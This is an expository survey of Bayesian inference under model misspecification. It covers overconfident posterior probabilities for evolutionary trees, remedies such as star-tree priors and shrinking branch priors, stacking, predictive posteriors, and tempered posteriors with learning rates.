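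An interval can reliably contain the pseudo-true effect and still miss the real one. Suppose that a treatment has no effect, but a missing variable makes the pseudo-true effect 0.1, and that each observation has a standard deviation of 1. A 95% interval that contains the pseudo-true effect exactly 95% of the time contains the real effect, zero, in 83% of data sets with 100 observations, 48% with 400 and 2% with 1,600. The sandwich covariance doesn't fix this, because V and J can agree even when a variable is missing.

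Nobre and colleagues simulated a case in which the exposure's true average effect was zero. They estimated the effect with a version of their method that averaged over differences between clusters when modelling the exposure. Without unmeasured confounding, the credible intervals contained the true effect about 88% to 92% of the time. Coverage fell to between 0% and 18% when the unobserved causes of exposure and outcome had a correlation of 0.7, and to at most 0.3% when those causes were identical.

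*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* examines when a Bayesian would want to act on the pseudo-true value. It removes sampling error by assuming that the decision-maker knows the exact distribution of the data, but not how far the model's equations are from the truth. The posterior for the real parameter then concentrates on the pseudo-true value only under special priors. A decision-maker with such a prior assumes that the misspecification is negligible, and still assumes that it is as small as possible after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong. Small changes to such a prior can stop the posterior from concentrating there.

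The same paper also proposes an interval for the true parameter in models with more equations than unknowns, where the equations can imply different values. The interval is centred on the pseudo-true value, and its width is proportional to the square root of a statistic that measures this disagreement. For example, if two equally weighted equations imply effects of 2.9 and 3.1, the pseudo-true effect is 3. If they imply 2 and 4, the pseudo-true effect is still 3, but the interval is ten times as wide.

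A more common approach is to set a limit on how wrong the model can be and report every value consistent with that limit. Stronger evidence against the model can then make the answer look more precise. For example, if the limit on the sum of the two equations' squared errors is 4, the range is 1.59 to 4.41 when the equations imply 2.9 and 3.1. When they imply 2 and 4, the range shrinks to between 2 and 4.

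The proposed interval has the right coverage on average over a class of priors, however large the misspecification is. Once the equations are weighted, those priors treat errors in every direction as equally plausible. If the errors all push the estimate the same way, as they might with a confounder, one wrong value can nearly satisfy all the equations, and the interval will be narrow. If there are only as many equations as unknowns, they can always be solved exactly, so the data cannot show any conflict between them.

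## Why are evolutionary trees reported with too much certainty?

Evolutionary biologists often use large data sets to choose between a few candidate family trees of species, all of them somewhat wrong, and many compare the trees with Bayes' rule. In the first such calculation, in 1996, Bruce Rannala and Ziheng Yang used 739 positions of mitochondrial DNA from five species of great apes, and the best tree had a posterior probability of 0.9999. Yang and Zhu call that figure uncomfortably high. They add that biologists now commonly print these probabilities only when they are below 100%, because most are 100%.

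Some of these results must be wrong, because they contradict each other. Using a different model of DNA change, a different selection of species, or protein sequences instead of the DNA that encodes them can produce a different tree, again with a probability close to one.

### From DNA sequences to probabilities of trees

The data are an alignment, a table with one row per species and one column, or site, per position in the DNA. A substitution model gives the rates at which each of the four DNA letters changes into the others. The simplest, the Jukes–Cantor model, uses the same rate for every change. A tree gives the order in which the species split, and the length of each branch is the expected number of changes per site along it. Together, a tree and a substitution model assign a probability to every possible column. The usual likelihood is the product of these probabilities over the columns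 in the alignment, as if the sites were independent. A Bayesian analysis then averages each tree's likelihood over a prior for the branch lengths.

With more than a few species, there are too many possible trees to list, so programs draw a sample of trees from the posterior (Berling, Klawitter and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate Bayesian phylogenetic point estimation using a tree distribution*). Biologists mostly care about clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. The programs estimate a clade's posterior probability as the fraction of sampled trees that contain it.

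Four species, A, B, C and D, are enough to show the problem. If the root's position is left unspecified, there are three possible trees: A with B and C with D, A with C and B with D, or A with D and B with C. In each, an internal branch connects the two pairs. If that branch has length zero, all three become the same star tree, in which four branches meet at one point.

### The star-tree paradox

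When A and B share one letter in a column and C and D share another, the column supports pairing A with B, because a single change on the internal branch explains it. A star tree has no internal branch, so the same pattern requires at least two changes that happen to match. These coincidences are equally common on average for all three pairings, so many biologists expected the posterior probability of each resolved tree to end up near one third.

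In *Polytomies and Bayesian Phylogenetic Inference*, Lewis, Holder and Holsinger (2005) simulated 25 alignments from a star tree with branches of length 0.05, using the Jukes–Cantor model to generate and analyse the data. With one site, the posterior probabilities of the three resolved trees were almost always close to one third. With 100,000 sites they varied widely, and one of them was 0.989 in one alignment and 0.955 in another.

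In an alignment of that length, about 141 columns will favour each pairing by chance, with a standard deviation of about 12, so one pairing will usually have a surplus. A surplus of a given size counts for just as much in a longer alignment, as a surplus of heads does over more tosses when Autzen compares head-biased and tail-biased models of a fair coin.

Researchers disagreed for a while about whether the problem would disappear in very long alignments. In 2005, Yang and Rannala tried to compute the limiting distribution of the probabilities but ran into numerical problems. A year later, Bryan Kolaczkowski and Joseph Thornton analysed idealised data in which every kind of column had exactly its expected frequency, and found equal support for the three trees. But exact frequencies remove the chance surplus that causes the problem. Real coins rarely land heads in exactly half of their flips,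 but if one did, the two hypotheses that it is biased would be tied, however many flips there were.

Steel and Matsen (2007), in *The Bayesian 'star paradox' persists for long finite sequences*, studied three species with a known root that all split at the same time. They assumed that the three resolved trees are equally probable beforehand and that the prior density for branch lengths is continuous and never zero. They proved that for any threshold below 1, such as 0.99, and for each of the three trees, the chance that the tree's posterior probability exceeds the threshold does not shrink to zero as the alignment grows. Falconnet (2009), in *Priors for the Bayesian star paradox*, extended the theorem to less regular priors, including some discontinuous ones.

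This can happen even when the substitution model is correct. Each resolved tree approaches the star tree as its internal branch shrinks to zero, so the true star tree lies on the boundary of all three models. As in Autzen's coin example, the problem is visible in the parameter estimates, because the estimated length of the internal branch is close to zero in all three trees.

The posterior isn't always equally likely to favour each tree. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* (2009) reports a 2008 study by Edward Susko of star trees with two long branches. He found that, in the limit of long alignments, the posterior favours the tree that pairs the two long branches. Species on long branches have changed a lot, so they share more letters by coincidence.

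### When the substitution model is also wrong

Suzuki, Glazko and Nei (2002), in *Overcredibility of molecular phylogenies obtained by Bayesian phylogenetics*, drew attention to the problem three years before Lewis and colleagues. They simulated 5,000 sites from each of the three possible trees for four species and joined them into one alignment of 15,000 sites, as biologists do when they combine genes. Each tree was right for only a third of the sites, so none was right for the whole alignment and none deserved strong support. But even with the right substitution model, one tree had a posterior probability of at least 95% in 21 of 50 alignments.

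Simplifying the substitution model increased the overconfidence. In one test, the simulated DNA had five times as many transitions as transversions, but the analysis used the Jukes–Cantor model, which implies a ratio of one to two. The share of alignments with a posterior of at least 95% rose to 72%. The share was 82% when the rate of change varied between sites and the analysis ignored this.

Suzuki and colleagues also simulated alignments of 15,000 sites from a star tree with branches of 0.05 and analyzed them with a wrong substitution model. One tree reached 95% posterior probability in 62% of the alignments. When Lewis and colleagues used the same star tree with the right model, this happened in only 2 of 25 alignments, although their alignments were more than six times as long. Most of the false certainty therefore seems to come from the wrong model, and only a little from the star tree.

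Yang and Zhu explain the difference by asking how the posterior behaves in the long run when two models are equally close to the truth. They distinguish three cases, which they call good, bad and ugly.

- **Good:** the posterior probability settles on one sensible value. This happens if the models are identical or overlap around the best-fitting value. For example, if one model allows head-probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, the other allows any value, and the coin is fair, the narrower model's probability approaches 5/6.
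- **Bad:** the probability keeps varying from one data set to the next, without settling at 0 or 1. This happens if the models become indistinguishable at their best-fitting values, whether or not they are right. The star tree with the right substitution model is an example.
- **Ugly:** the probability goes to 0 in some data sets and to 1 in others. This happens if the models are equally wrong and make different predictions, like the head-probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for a fair coin, where the log odds follow a random walk.

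A wrong model can make the bad case much worse without turning it into the ugly one. In one of Yang and Zhu's examples, a balance's measurement errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two hypotheses are that it is biased upwards or downwards. If the analysis uses the correct standard deviation, one hypothesis gets a posterior probability above 95% in about 10% of large data sets. If it assumes a standard deviation of one third, this happens in about 58%.

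They then applied the classification to trees. They simulated alignments from a star tree for four species, with branch lengths of 0.2 and rates of change that varied between sites, and analysed them with a model that assumed equal rates. The best-fitting internal branch has a length of 0.0104 in each of the three resolved trees, although the true length is zero. This is probably because fast-changing sites produce more chance matches between species than the equal-rates model predicts, and an internal branch accounts for some of the excess. Each tree can do this for only one of the three pairings of species, so the resolved trees make different predictions and are equally wrong. The share of simulated alignments in which one tree had a probability above 99% rose from 8% for the shortest alignments to 97% for the longest.

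Yang and Zhu think this case is closest to real analyses. Every substitution model is wrong to some extent, and biologists mostly use unrooted trees because lineages rarely change at the same steady rate. In their three-species example, if all lineages change at the same rate and the analysis assumes this, the best-fitting internal branch length stays at zero, and ignoring the variation between sites leaves the comparison in the bad case.

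In practice, one tree is usually true, so a model that uses it is probably a little less wrong than models that use the others. Yang and Zhu simulated this case too, with an internal branch of 0.002, or one change per 500 sites, and again ignored the variation in rates. They made 1,000 alignments of each length.

| Sites | A wrong tree above 95% | A wrong tree above 99% | The true tree below 1% |
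|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 26.6% | 16.6% | 25.0% |
| 100,000 | 11.5% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 sites made near-certain wrong answers more than four times as common. A million sites removed the errors here, but the number needed depends on the length of the internal branch. For short branches, the true tree's average lead per site is roughly proportional to the branch length, while the chance variation per site hardly depends on it. A branch ten times shorter would therefore need about a hundred times as many sites, more than many genomes contain.

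*Fine-Scale Phylogenetic Discordance across the House Mouse Genome* (2009) analysed 14,081 stretches of the mouse genome separately. In 84.9% of them, a single tree had a posterior probability of at least 0.9, although different stretches supported different trees. To check for the star-tree paradox, the study tested whether each internal branch could have a length of zero, and ruled this out in all but 247 stretches. The paradox is therefore unlikely to explain most of the high probabilities. The test doesn't exclude a wrong substitution model, because the best-fitting internal branch in Yang and Zhu's simulation was also longer than zero, and a long alignment would pass the same test. Stretches of a genome can also have different histories, so disagreement between them isn't proof of error.

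### Clade probabilities and bootstrap support

Biologists used the bootstrap to measure confidence in a clade before they used posterior probabilities. They draw columns at random from the alignment, with replacement, to make new alignments of the same length, then find the best tree for each. Bootstrap support is the percentage of these trees that contain the clade, and it is usually lower than the posterior probability. In a large study of mammals that Suzuki and colleagues discuss, 11 of 27 internal branches reached 95% only on the Bayesian measure, and none did so only on the bootstrap. Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, found that posterior probabilities reached 100% where bootstrap support was around 80%.

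The mammal researchers concluded that bootstrap support was too low, while Suzuki and colleagues concluded that posterior probabilities were too high. In the simulations by Suzuki and colleagues, bootstrap support reached 95% in at most 4% of alignments in nearly every setting.

Bootstrap support and Bayesian posterior probability measure different things, so the gap between them cannot settle whether the posteriors are too high. A widely used rule treats bootstrap support of 70% as strong. According to Simmons and Norton (2014), the rule comes from a 1993 simulation study by Hillis and Bull, in which clades with more than 70% support were real over 95% of the time. Hillis and Bull warned that their conditions favoured accurate trees, but most of the 2,123 papers that had cited them by September 2014 did so to justify the threshold. Where the rule holds, 70% bootstrap support and 95% posterior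 probability express similar confidence.

Posterior probabilities are more reliable when the model is right. Suzuki and colleagues describe another group's simulation, based on a tree of 23 snake species, in which the analysis used the same substitution model that had generated the data. Posterior probabilities and bootstrap values both tended to understate how often the clades were correct, but the posterior probabilities were closer. John Huelsenbeck and Bruce Rannala reported in 2004 that posterior probabilities match the share of correct trees if the model is right and the simulated trees and branch lengths come from the prior. When the model was too simple, the posterior put too much probability on too few trees, and oversimplification affected it more than the bootstrap. Unnecessarily complex models did much less harm, so Huelsenbeck and Rannala recommended using the most complex models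 available.

Under a wrong model, the bootstrap is less prone to overconfidence than the posterior, but it can still strongly support a wrong tree. Yang and Zhu show this advantage with a fair coin and two models that put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. When there are many tosses, bootstrap support for either model is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one of them has at least 95% support in about 10% of data sets. The posterior for one of them exceeds 95% in nearly all data sets. But the bootstrap only measures how much the result changes when the alignment's columns are resampled. *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models* (2019) points out that an oversimplified model can lead to the wrong tree even with unlimited data, typically when long branches are separated by a short one. Nearly every resampled alignment would then give the same wrong tree.

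More recent evidence suggests that neither measure is reliable for large collections of closely related sequences. *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data* (2025) compared five measures of support on simulated data of this kind, and all five were too high. Support was most inflated for a simple method that considers only trees with the fewest possible changes, then for the Bayesian program MrBayes, even with its most general model settings, and then for a fast version of the bootstrap.

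### Allowing unresolved trees

Lewis and colleagues proposed giving the star tree its own prior probability. They illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 475 times in 1,000 flips. If the only hypotheses are a bias towards heads and a bias towards tails, the tails hypothesis has a posterior probability of about 94%. If a fair coin is added as a third hypothesis and each has a prior probability of one third, the posterior probability is about 78% for the fair coin and about 20% for the tails hypothesis.

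The program adds or deletes internal branches as it samples, so that it can move between tree models with different numbers of branches. Lewis (2026) still teaches these moves in a university course. Six species have 105 fully resolved unrooted trees and 131 partly or wholly unresolved ones, so equal priors on all these trees put more than half of the probability on unresolved trees. Lewis and colleagues suggest that an even stronger prior against resolution can be useful, because a clade that keeps high support under such a prior is more convincing.

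Yang and Zhu object that it may be biologically implausible for several lineages to split at exactly the same time, but this can plausibly happen when, for example, rising seas divide several populations at once. *Generalizing Bayesian phylogenetics to infer shared evolutionary events* (2022) allowed for such events in two groups of Philippine geckos. In each group, all the trees without shared or multiple splits had a combined posterior probability below 0.00003. This figure also comes from comparing approximate models, so it may also be overconfident.

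A wrong substitution model creates a more serious difficulty. In Yang and Zhu's simulation with unequal rates, the best-fitting internal branch length is 0.0104, whereas the star tree fixes that length at zero. The star tree has the right branching order, but combined with the wrong substitution model it is further from the truth than any of the three resolved trees. If it were among the candidates, its posterior probability would eventually fall to zero, and the three resolved trees would compete as before.

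### Shorter branches in the prior

Another proposal keeps only resolved trees but makes the prior favour shorter internal branches as the alignment grows. Yang (2008), in *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference*, recommends shrinking the prior mean faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of sites. A chance surplus of sites supporting one pairing looks like an internal branch with a length of order 1/√n, so the prior mean has to be well below that to discount it. An exponential prior with mean μ penalizes a branch of length t by t/μ nats. If μ shrank as fast as 1/n, this penalty would grow in proportion to n, as the evidence for a real branch does, and could cancel that evidence.

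With the default prior, Yang's analyses of mitochondrial genes from baleen whales gave high probabilities to conflicting trees when he changed the model, the species or the type of data. He then tried a prior mean of 0.1 × n^(−2/3), where n is the number of sites, which is 0.001 for 1,000 sites and 0.00001 for a million. The new prior weakened the support for the unstable relationships, but only "to some extent".

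Yang and Zhu call the shrinking prior non-Bayesian because a prior that depends on the amount of data cannot describe what someone believed before seeing any. They also note that the posterior is extremely sensitive to the prior with either repair. When the substitution model is wrong, the shrinking prior has the same weakness as the star tree. It can only delay the false certainty, because evidence for the spurious branch of length 0.0104 grows in proportion to n, faster than the prior's penalty.

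Another problem is bias towards particular trees, such as those that pair long branches. Susko (2015) offers corrections that biologists can calculate with existing software to check the reported support, and he found them highly effective in simulations.

### Better substitution models

A wrong substitution model causes much of the overconfidence, so a better one reduces it. In simulations by Suzuki and colleagues where rates varied between sites, allowing for the variation reduced the share of alignments with a posterior of at least 95% from 82% to 44%. That 44% was about the same as in their simulations with equal rates, and probably reflects the mixture of three trees in one alignment, which a better substitution model cannot correct.

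Yang and Zhu doubt that refinements will be enough, since extreme probabilities have persisted through three decades of work on richer models. They also report evidence against a popular explanation, that the models ignore dependence between sites and so count some information twice. If this were the main cause, the problem should be worse in genes, where sites interact, than in DNA that doesn't code for proteins, but they found the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because non-coding DNA also changes faster and so contains more information.

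The coverage of credible sets of trees has also been hard to measure, because every tree in a posterior sample may be different. Klawitter and Drummond (2026), in *Bayesian credible sets for phylogenetic tree topologies*, developed efficient ways to construct such sets and test their coverage. These tests usually simulate data from the assumed model, so they can reveal errors in the software or the approximation but not in the model itself. In a horsefly example from *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* (2026), all the parameter estimates were well calibrated on data simulated from the fitted model, but trees simulated from that model differed visibly from the trees inferred from the real sequences.

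## What can still be predicted well when every model is wrong?

Nobody can go back and watch an ancestral species split, so a confident but wrong conclusion about an evolutionary tree may never be discovered. Forecasts of observable things, such as the next coin flip or the next column of an alignment, can be checked, and Bayes' rule limits how badly they can do even if every candidate model is false.

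### A limit on the total log loss

Suppose that someone forecasts a series of observations one at a time, using the posterior predictive from all the earlier ones. Each forecast gives the next observation a probability of

(sum of prior × likelihood with the new observation) ÷ (the same sum without it)

When these probabilities are multiplied together, every sum cancels except the last. The probability that the forecasts gave to the whole series is therefore

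Σ πₖ pₖ(x₁, …, xₙ)

where πₖ is the prior probability of candidate k and pₖ is its likelihood. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking negative logarithms gives, for every candidate k,

total log loss of the Bayesian forecasts ≤ total log loss of candidate k + ln(1/πₖ)

If two coin models have equal prior probability, the total log loss of the Bayesian forecasts exceeds that of the better model by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This holds for any sequence of heads and tails, even one that an opponent picks to make the forecasts worse. With 250 programs of equal prior probability, the limit is 5.5 nats.

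If the head-probability can be anything between 0 and 1, each single value has a prior probability of zero, so the bound is infinite. But a similar argument shows that, with a uniform prior, the total log loss of the Bayesian forecasts over n flips is at most ln(n + 1) nats more than that of the best value chosen in hindsight. For 1,000 flips, this is 6.9 nats.

The comparison is only with single candidates, and even the best of them may predict badly. For example, if a coin is fair but the candidate models give heads a probability of 0.1 or 0.2, Bayesian forecasts are about as bad as those of the 0.2 model.

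The bound also applies only to predictions of observable data. With three trees of equal prior probability, the total log score of the forecasts for an alignment's columns is at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, below that of the best tree. This holds even when a wrong tree has a posterior probability above 99%, as in some of Yang and Zhu's simulations, so the bound doesn't help a biologist who wants to know the branching order.

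A low log loss does not guarantee good decisions under another loss. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and the two candidate models give heads a probability of 0.02 and 0.6. The 0.6 model has the smaller KL divergence, 0.18 nats against 0.58, because log loss heavily penalizes the 0.02 model for every head. The posterior therefore concentrates on 0.6, and someone who uses it to guess each flip will guess heads and be wrong 70% of the time, compared with 30% for someone who uses the 0.02 model and guesses tails.

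### What concentration costs

For a fair coin, the posterior predictive starts as an equal mixture of the 0.4 and 0.6 models, which forecasts perfectly, but it loses about 0.02 nats per flip once the posterior has settled on one of them. Over 10,000 flips, the Bayesian forecasts finish an average of 189 nats behind the fixed mixture. The better of the two models, chosen in hindsight, finishes 188 nats behind it, so the guarantee holds but doesn't help. (While the posterior is still spread out, Bayesian forecasts can also beat every single candidate, an effect that Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen call hypercompression.)

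One remedy that follows from the bound is to add the mixture to the candidate models. If a head-probability of 0.5 is a third candidate with a prior of one third, the total log loss of the Bayesian forecasts is at most 1.1 nats higher than that candidate's. Yao and colleagues would ideally do something similar in general by building a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases. They note that this can take a lot of thought and computation, so they also offer a way to combine models that were already fitted separately.

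### Choosing weights by their forecasts

Their method is stacking, which Bhide and colleagues adapted for the hurricane programs. It chooses non-negative weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to one and maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) )

Here p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) is the probability that model k gives to observation i after fitting all the other observations. Leaving out observation i keeps a flexible model from scoring well just by fitting the noise in that observation. The logarithm applies to the mixture's forecast, so a model can gain weight by doing well on observations that the others predict badly.

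Suppose a coin lands heads 5,060 times in 10,000 flips, and the two candidate models put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. Stacking gives the 0.6 model a weight of 0.53 and the 0.4 model a weight of 0.47, so its forecast probability of heads is 0.506. Bayes' rule gives odds of about 10²¹ to one in favor of the 0.6 model.

In their main illustration, Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models had the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability, puts all the weight on the model with mean 3, while stacking keeps a combination of models. Over 500 repetitions, stacking's forecasts of new data had a better average log score than those of Bayesian model averaging, except in extremely small samples,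 and its point predictions had a smaller squared error.

The model with mean 3 loses 0.08 nats per observation relative to the true distribution. A mixture that puts weight 0.6 on the mean-3 model and 0.4 on the mean-4 model loses about 0.011, a seventh as much.

Yao and colleagues then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of the model with mean 4 to the list. Each copy received its own share of prior probability, so Bayesian model averaging put more weight on that model and its forecasts got worse. Stacking was unaffected, because the copies add no new mixtures.

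Stacking can overfit when data are scarce, because it estimates the weights from noisy scores. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores were poor estimates of performance on new data when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. In a test with 15 nested regressions, the largest of which was true, stacking was unstable in extremely small samples. In large samples it gave nearly all the weight to the true model, but Bayesian model averaging did not, which they attribute to the priors on the coefficients. When there are many candidates, they suggest putting a prior on the weights to stabilize them.

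A weighted average of forecasts also can't reproduce every truth, a limitation Yoo (2018) considers in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. In another test by Yao and colleagues, the outcome depended on the sum of 15 variables, and each candidate used only one of them. No weighted average of these forecasts matches a forecast based on the sum. Stacking still did best of the seven methods they compared, but the poor candidates limited all seven. For a fair coin with candidate probabilities of heads of 0.1 and 0.2, stacking puts all its weight on 0.2, just as Bayes' rule does.

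A model's stacking weight is not the probability that the model is true. Yao and colleagues combined eight models of whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh would switch away from a well contaminated with arsenic. A flexible model got most of the weight, but a simple special case of it got 0.09. If the simple model were true, the flexible one would be true too. The simple model seems to have received weight because it smooths out an implausible dip in the flexible model's curve at short distances.

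### Posteriors trained to predict

The same idea works for a continuous parameter, where there is a whole distribution of weights to choose. As Jewson explains, the ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over parameter values that minimises

Σᵢ (average over Q of −ln p(xᵢ; θ)) + KL(Q‖prior)

The first term rewards fit to the data and the second keeps Q close to the prior. A predictive version changes the order of the average and the logarithm in the first term:

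Σᵢ −ln (average over Q of p(xᵢ; θ)) + KL(Q‖prior)

For a fair coin, models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally wrong, so the weighted average of their expected losses is the same for any weights. The expected loss of the averaged forecast does depend on the weights, and it is lowest when they are equal.

*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) is one of the earliest attempts to compute something like this, using approximations to both the log loss and the posterior. *Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD* (Shen et al., 2024) develops a version for deterministic mathematical models, whose forecasts lose all their spread once the posterior concentrates on one parameter value. It scores forecasts by the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions without needing a likelihood. *Predictive variational inference*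 (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024) gives practical algorithms for several scores, including some for simulators whose likelihood can't be calculated.

The most general theory is in McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*. It allows any proper scoring rule, meaning a score that no forecast can improve on average by departing from the truth. The results assume independent observations and a large sample:

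- If some mixture of parameter values forecasts better than the best single value, the predictive posterior forecasts strictly better than the ordinary one. It also beats generalised posteriors, which replace the log-likelihood with another loss.
- If the model is true, the two kinds of posterior forecast almost equally well, and any difference shrinks roughly as ln(n)/√n.
- If some mixture reproduces the truth exactly, the forecasts converge to the truth. With log loss, 95% prediction sets then contain new observations 95% of the time in the limit.

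When no mixture matches the truth, the theory doesn't guarantee correct coverage, but forecasts can still improve a lot. McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their colours and brightness, using a regression with 21 parameters. Redshifts have a long upper tail that this regression cannot reproduce. The ordinary posterior's prediction intervals were overconfident at nominal levels above 90%. The predictive posterior had far better coverage and a lower log loss on held-out data.

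Engineers often face a harder setting, with a slow simulator and a single set of measurements. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, first fitted a straight line to 40 noisy points from a curve. As they made the curve bend more, the predictive posterior's intervals widened, but the ordinary posterior's intervals hardly changed. They then simulated a contaminant spreading through porous ground and added adjustable terms to the equations where the physics was uncertain. Combining these terms with a predictive posterior gave better-calibrated forecasts and less biased parameter estimates than the standard approach.

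White and colleagues call the study preliminary. They score each data set as one joint observation, so theorems about many independent observations do not apply. The averaged likelihood is also harder to estimate by sampling than the average log-likelihood, so it can require many more runs of a slow simulator.

Predictive posteriors are also hard to compute. They have no explicit formula, even for simple models, and no simple rule for updating them with each new observation. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling m parameter values together and scoring the average of their forecasts. Under log loss, this is the same as fitting an equally weighted mixture of m copies of the model, with the likelihood raised to a power. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. In practice, the method is therefore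 close to adding mixtures to the list of candidates, as in the fair coin example.

### What the remaining spread means

Lai and colleagues work through a normal model with an unknown mean and a standard deviation fixed at 1, when the data really have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior narrows around 0, while the predictive posterior settles at a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √3 (about 1.73). Averaging the model over this distribution gives a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, which is the true variance of the data.

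This spread describes new observations, not uncertainty about the mean. After 10,000 observations, the average is typically within about 0.02 of the true mean, but the 95% predictive interval still runs from −3.4 to 3.4. Someone who wants to measure uncertainty about the mean should use the sandwich covariance instead.

Lai and colleagues interpret the spread as variation in the population, as if each observation had its own parameter value. McLatchie and colleagues similarly interpret the weight on a parameter value as the share of the data that the value describes best. This interpretation is right when the parameter does vary. Lai and colleagues simulated noisy microscope images of a protein that opens by different amounts in different molecules. Their method accurately recovered the distribution of openings from 10,000 images, while the ordinary posterior collapsed to a single opening.

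But in the normal example, that interpretation may be wrong. Each observation could have its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution centered on 0 with standard deviation √3, plus noise with standard deviation 1. Or all observations could share a mean of 0 and have noise with standard deviation 2. Both processes give the data the same distribution, so we could not tell them apart even with unlimited data.

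The same ambiguity affects an analysis of 5,988 golf putts. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for the chance of success at each distance, and the predictive posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. They suggest that there may be two groups of professional golfers. However, the analysis uses only the distance and result of each putt, so two groups could show up only through the shape of the overall curve. Lai and colleagues also fitted a model based on the geometry of the shot. It matched the data well, and its predictive posterior was narrow. The two peaks therefore probably arose because the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

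A wide predictive posterior is still a useful warning, and it can show which part of the model needs work. Lai and colleagues modelled voter turnout in the 2000 American election with one income effect for all states. The predictive posterior was noticeably wider for Alaska and Kentucky, and when they let the effect vary by state, those two states did have different slopes.

A narrow predictive posterior is only weak evidence that the model is right. Suppose the true standard deviation in the normal example is 0.5 instead of 2, while the model still fixes it at 1. The forecasts are already too wide, and averaging over different means can only widen them, so the best distribution over means puts all its weight on the true mean. The predictive posterior concentrates there as data accumulate, just as it would if the model were correct, but the forecasts' standard deviation stays twice as large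 as it should be.

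## Does giving the data less weight correct the overconfidence?

Someone who wants to know a mean, and not only to forecast new observations, needs a posterior whose width matches the real error of the estimate. A simple way to widen a posterior that is too narrow is to count the data for less. The power posterior, or tempered posterior, raises the likelihood to a power w, the learning rate:

power posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

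This is the ordinary posterior when w = 1 and the prior when w = 0. With w = 0.5, a hundred observations carry as much weight as fifty normally would. That is the right correction for the device that enters every coin flip twice, because entering each flip twice squares the likelihood and w = 0.5 takes the square root.

In the normal model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 2, the power posterior for the mean with weight w has a variance of about 1/(wn). The sample mean has a variance of 4/n across data sets, so w = 0.25 makes the two variances equal. With 100 observations, the 95% credible interval then extends 0.392 on either side of the sample mean instead of 0.196, and its coverage rises from 67% to 95%.

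A lower learning rate w makes the posterior concentrate more slowly, but it doesn't change which model is least wrong, because it multiplies each observation's contribution to the log odds by w. Suppose the coin is fair and the two candidate models give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. With w = 0.25, a model needs a surplus of 46 heads or tails to pass 99% posterior probability, instead of 12 at full weight. After 10,000 flips, one model is above 99% in 65% of repetitions, compared with 91% at full weight. After a million flips, one is above 99% in 96% of repetitions even with w = 0.25.

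### Where the learning rate comes from

Raising a likelihood to a power may look arbitrary. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, argue that it belongs to a more general way of updating beliefs, which needs only a loss function that connects the parameter to the data. Their generalised posterior is the distribution Q over parameter values that minimises

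w × (average over Q of ℓ(θ, x)) + KL(Q‖prior)

where ℓ(θ, x) is the total loss of parameter value θ on the data x. The solution is

Q*(θ) = prior(θ) × exp(−w ℓ(θ, x)) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take logarithms of Q* and substitute them into KL(Q‖Q*). Rearranging the result gives

w × (average over Q of ℓ(θ, x)) + KL(Q‖prior) = KL(Q‖Q*) − ln Z

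Z does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖Q*) is never negative and is zero only if Q equals Q*, so Q* is the only minimiser. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, Q* is the power posterior, and w = 1 gives Bayes' rule.

The KL divergence is used to measure the distance from the prior because it makes updating order-coherent. This means that someone who updates on half of the data, and then uses the result as the prior for the other half, ends up with the same beliefs as someone who uses all the data at once. The formula for Q* has this property because the exponentials of the two losses multiply. *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (Bissiri and Walker, 2012) shows that the KL divergence is the key to turning such losses into probabilities.

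Other measures of distance can fail this test. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal probability, and each of two observations gives hypothesis A a loss of 0 and hypothesis B a loss of 0.4. If we replace the KL divergence with half the chi-squared divergence (half the sum of (Q − prior)²/prior), updating on the observations one at a time gives A a probability of 0.696, while updating on both together gives 0.700. With the KL divergence and w = 1, both methods give 0.690.

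The derivation explains why a learning rate w should appear, but it doesn't supply a value. For example, minimising the total absolute error gives the same estimate of a median whether the errors are in metres or centimetres. But switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the loss by 100, which makes the generalised posterior far narrower unless w changes too. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the same applies to a misspecified likelihood, since multiplying the log loss by a positive constant doesn't change the pseudo-true value.

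Order-coherence also assumes that w stays fixed. An analyst who re-estimates w as data arrive has to reweight all the earlier observations. Setting w below 1 also weakens the guarantee on forecasts. Their total log loss can exceed that of candidate k by up to ln(1/πₖ)/w, where πₖ is the candidate's prior probability, so this bound is four times as large at w = 0.25 as at w = 1.

### One learning rate for several parameters

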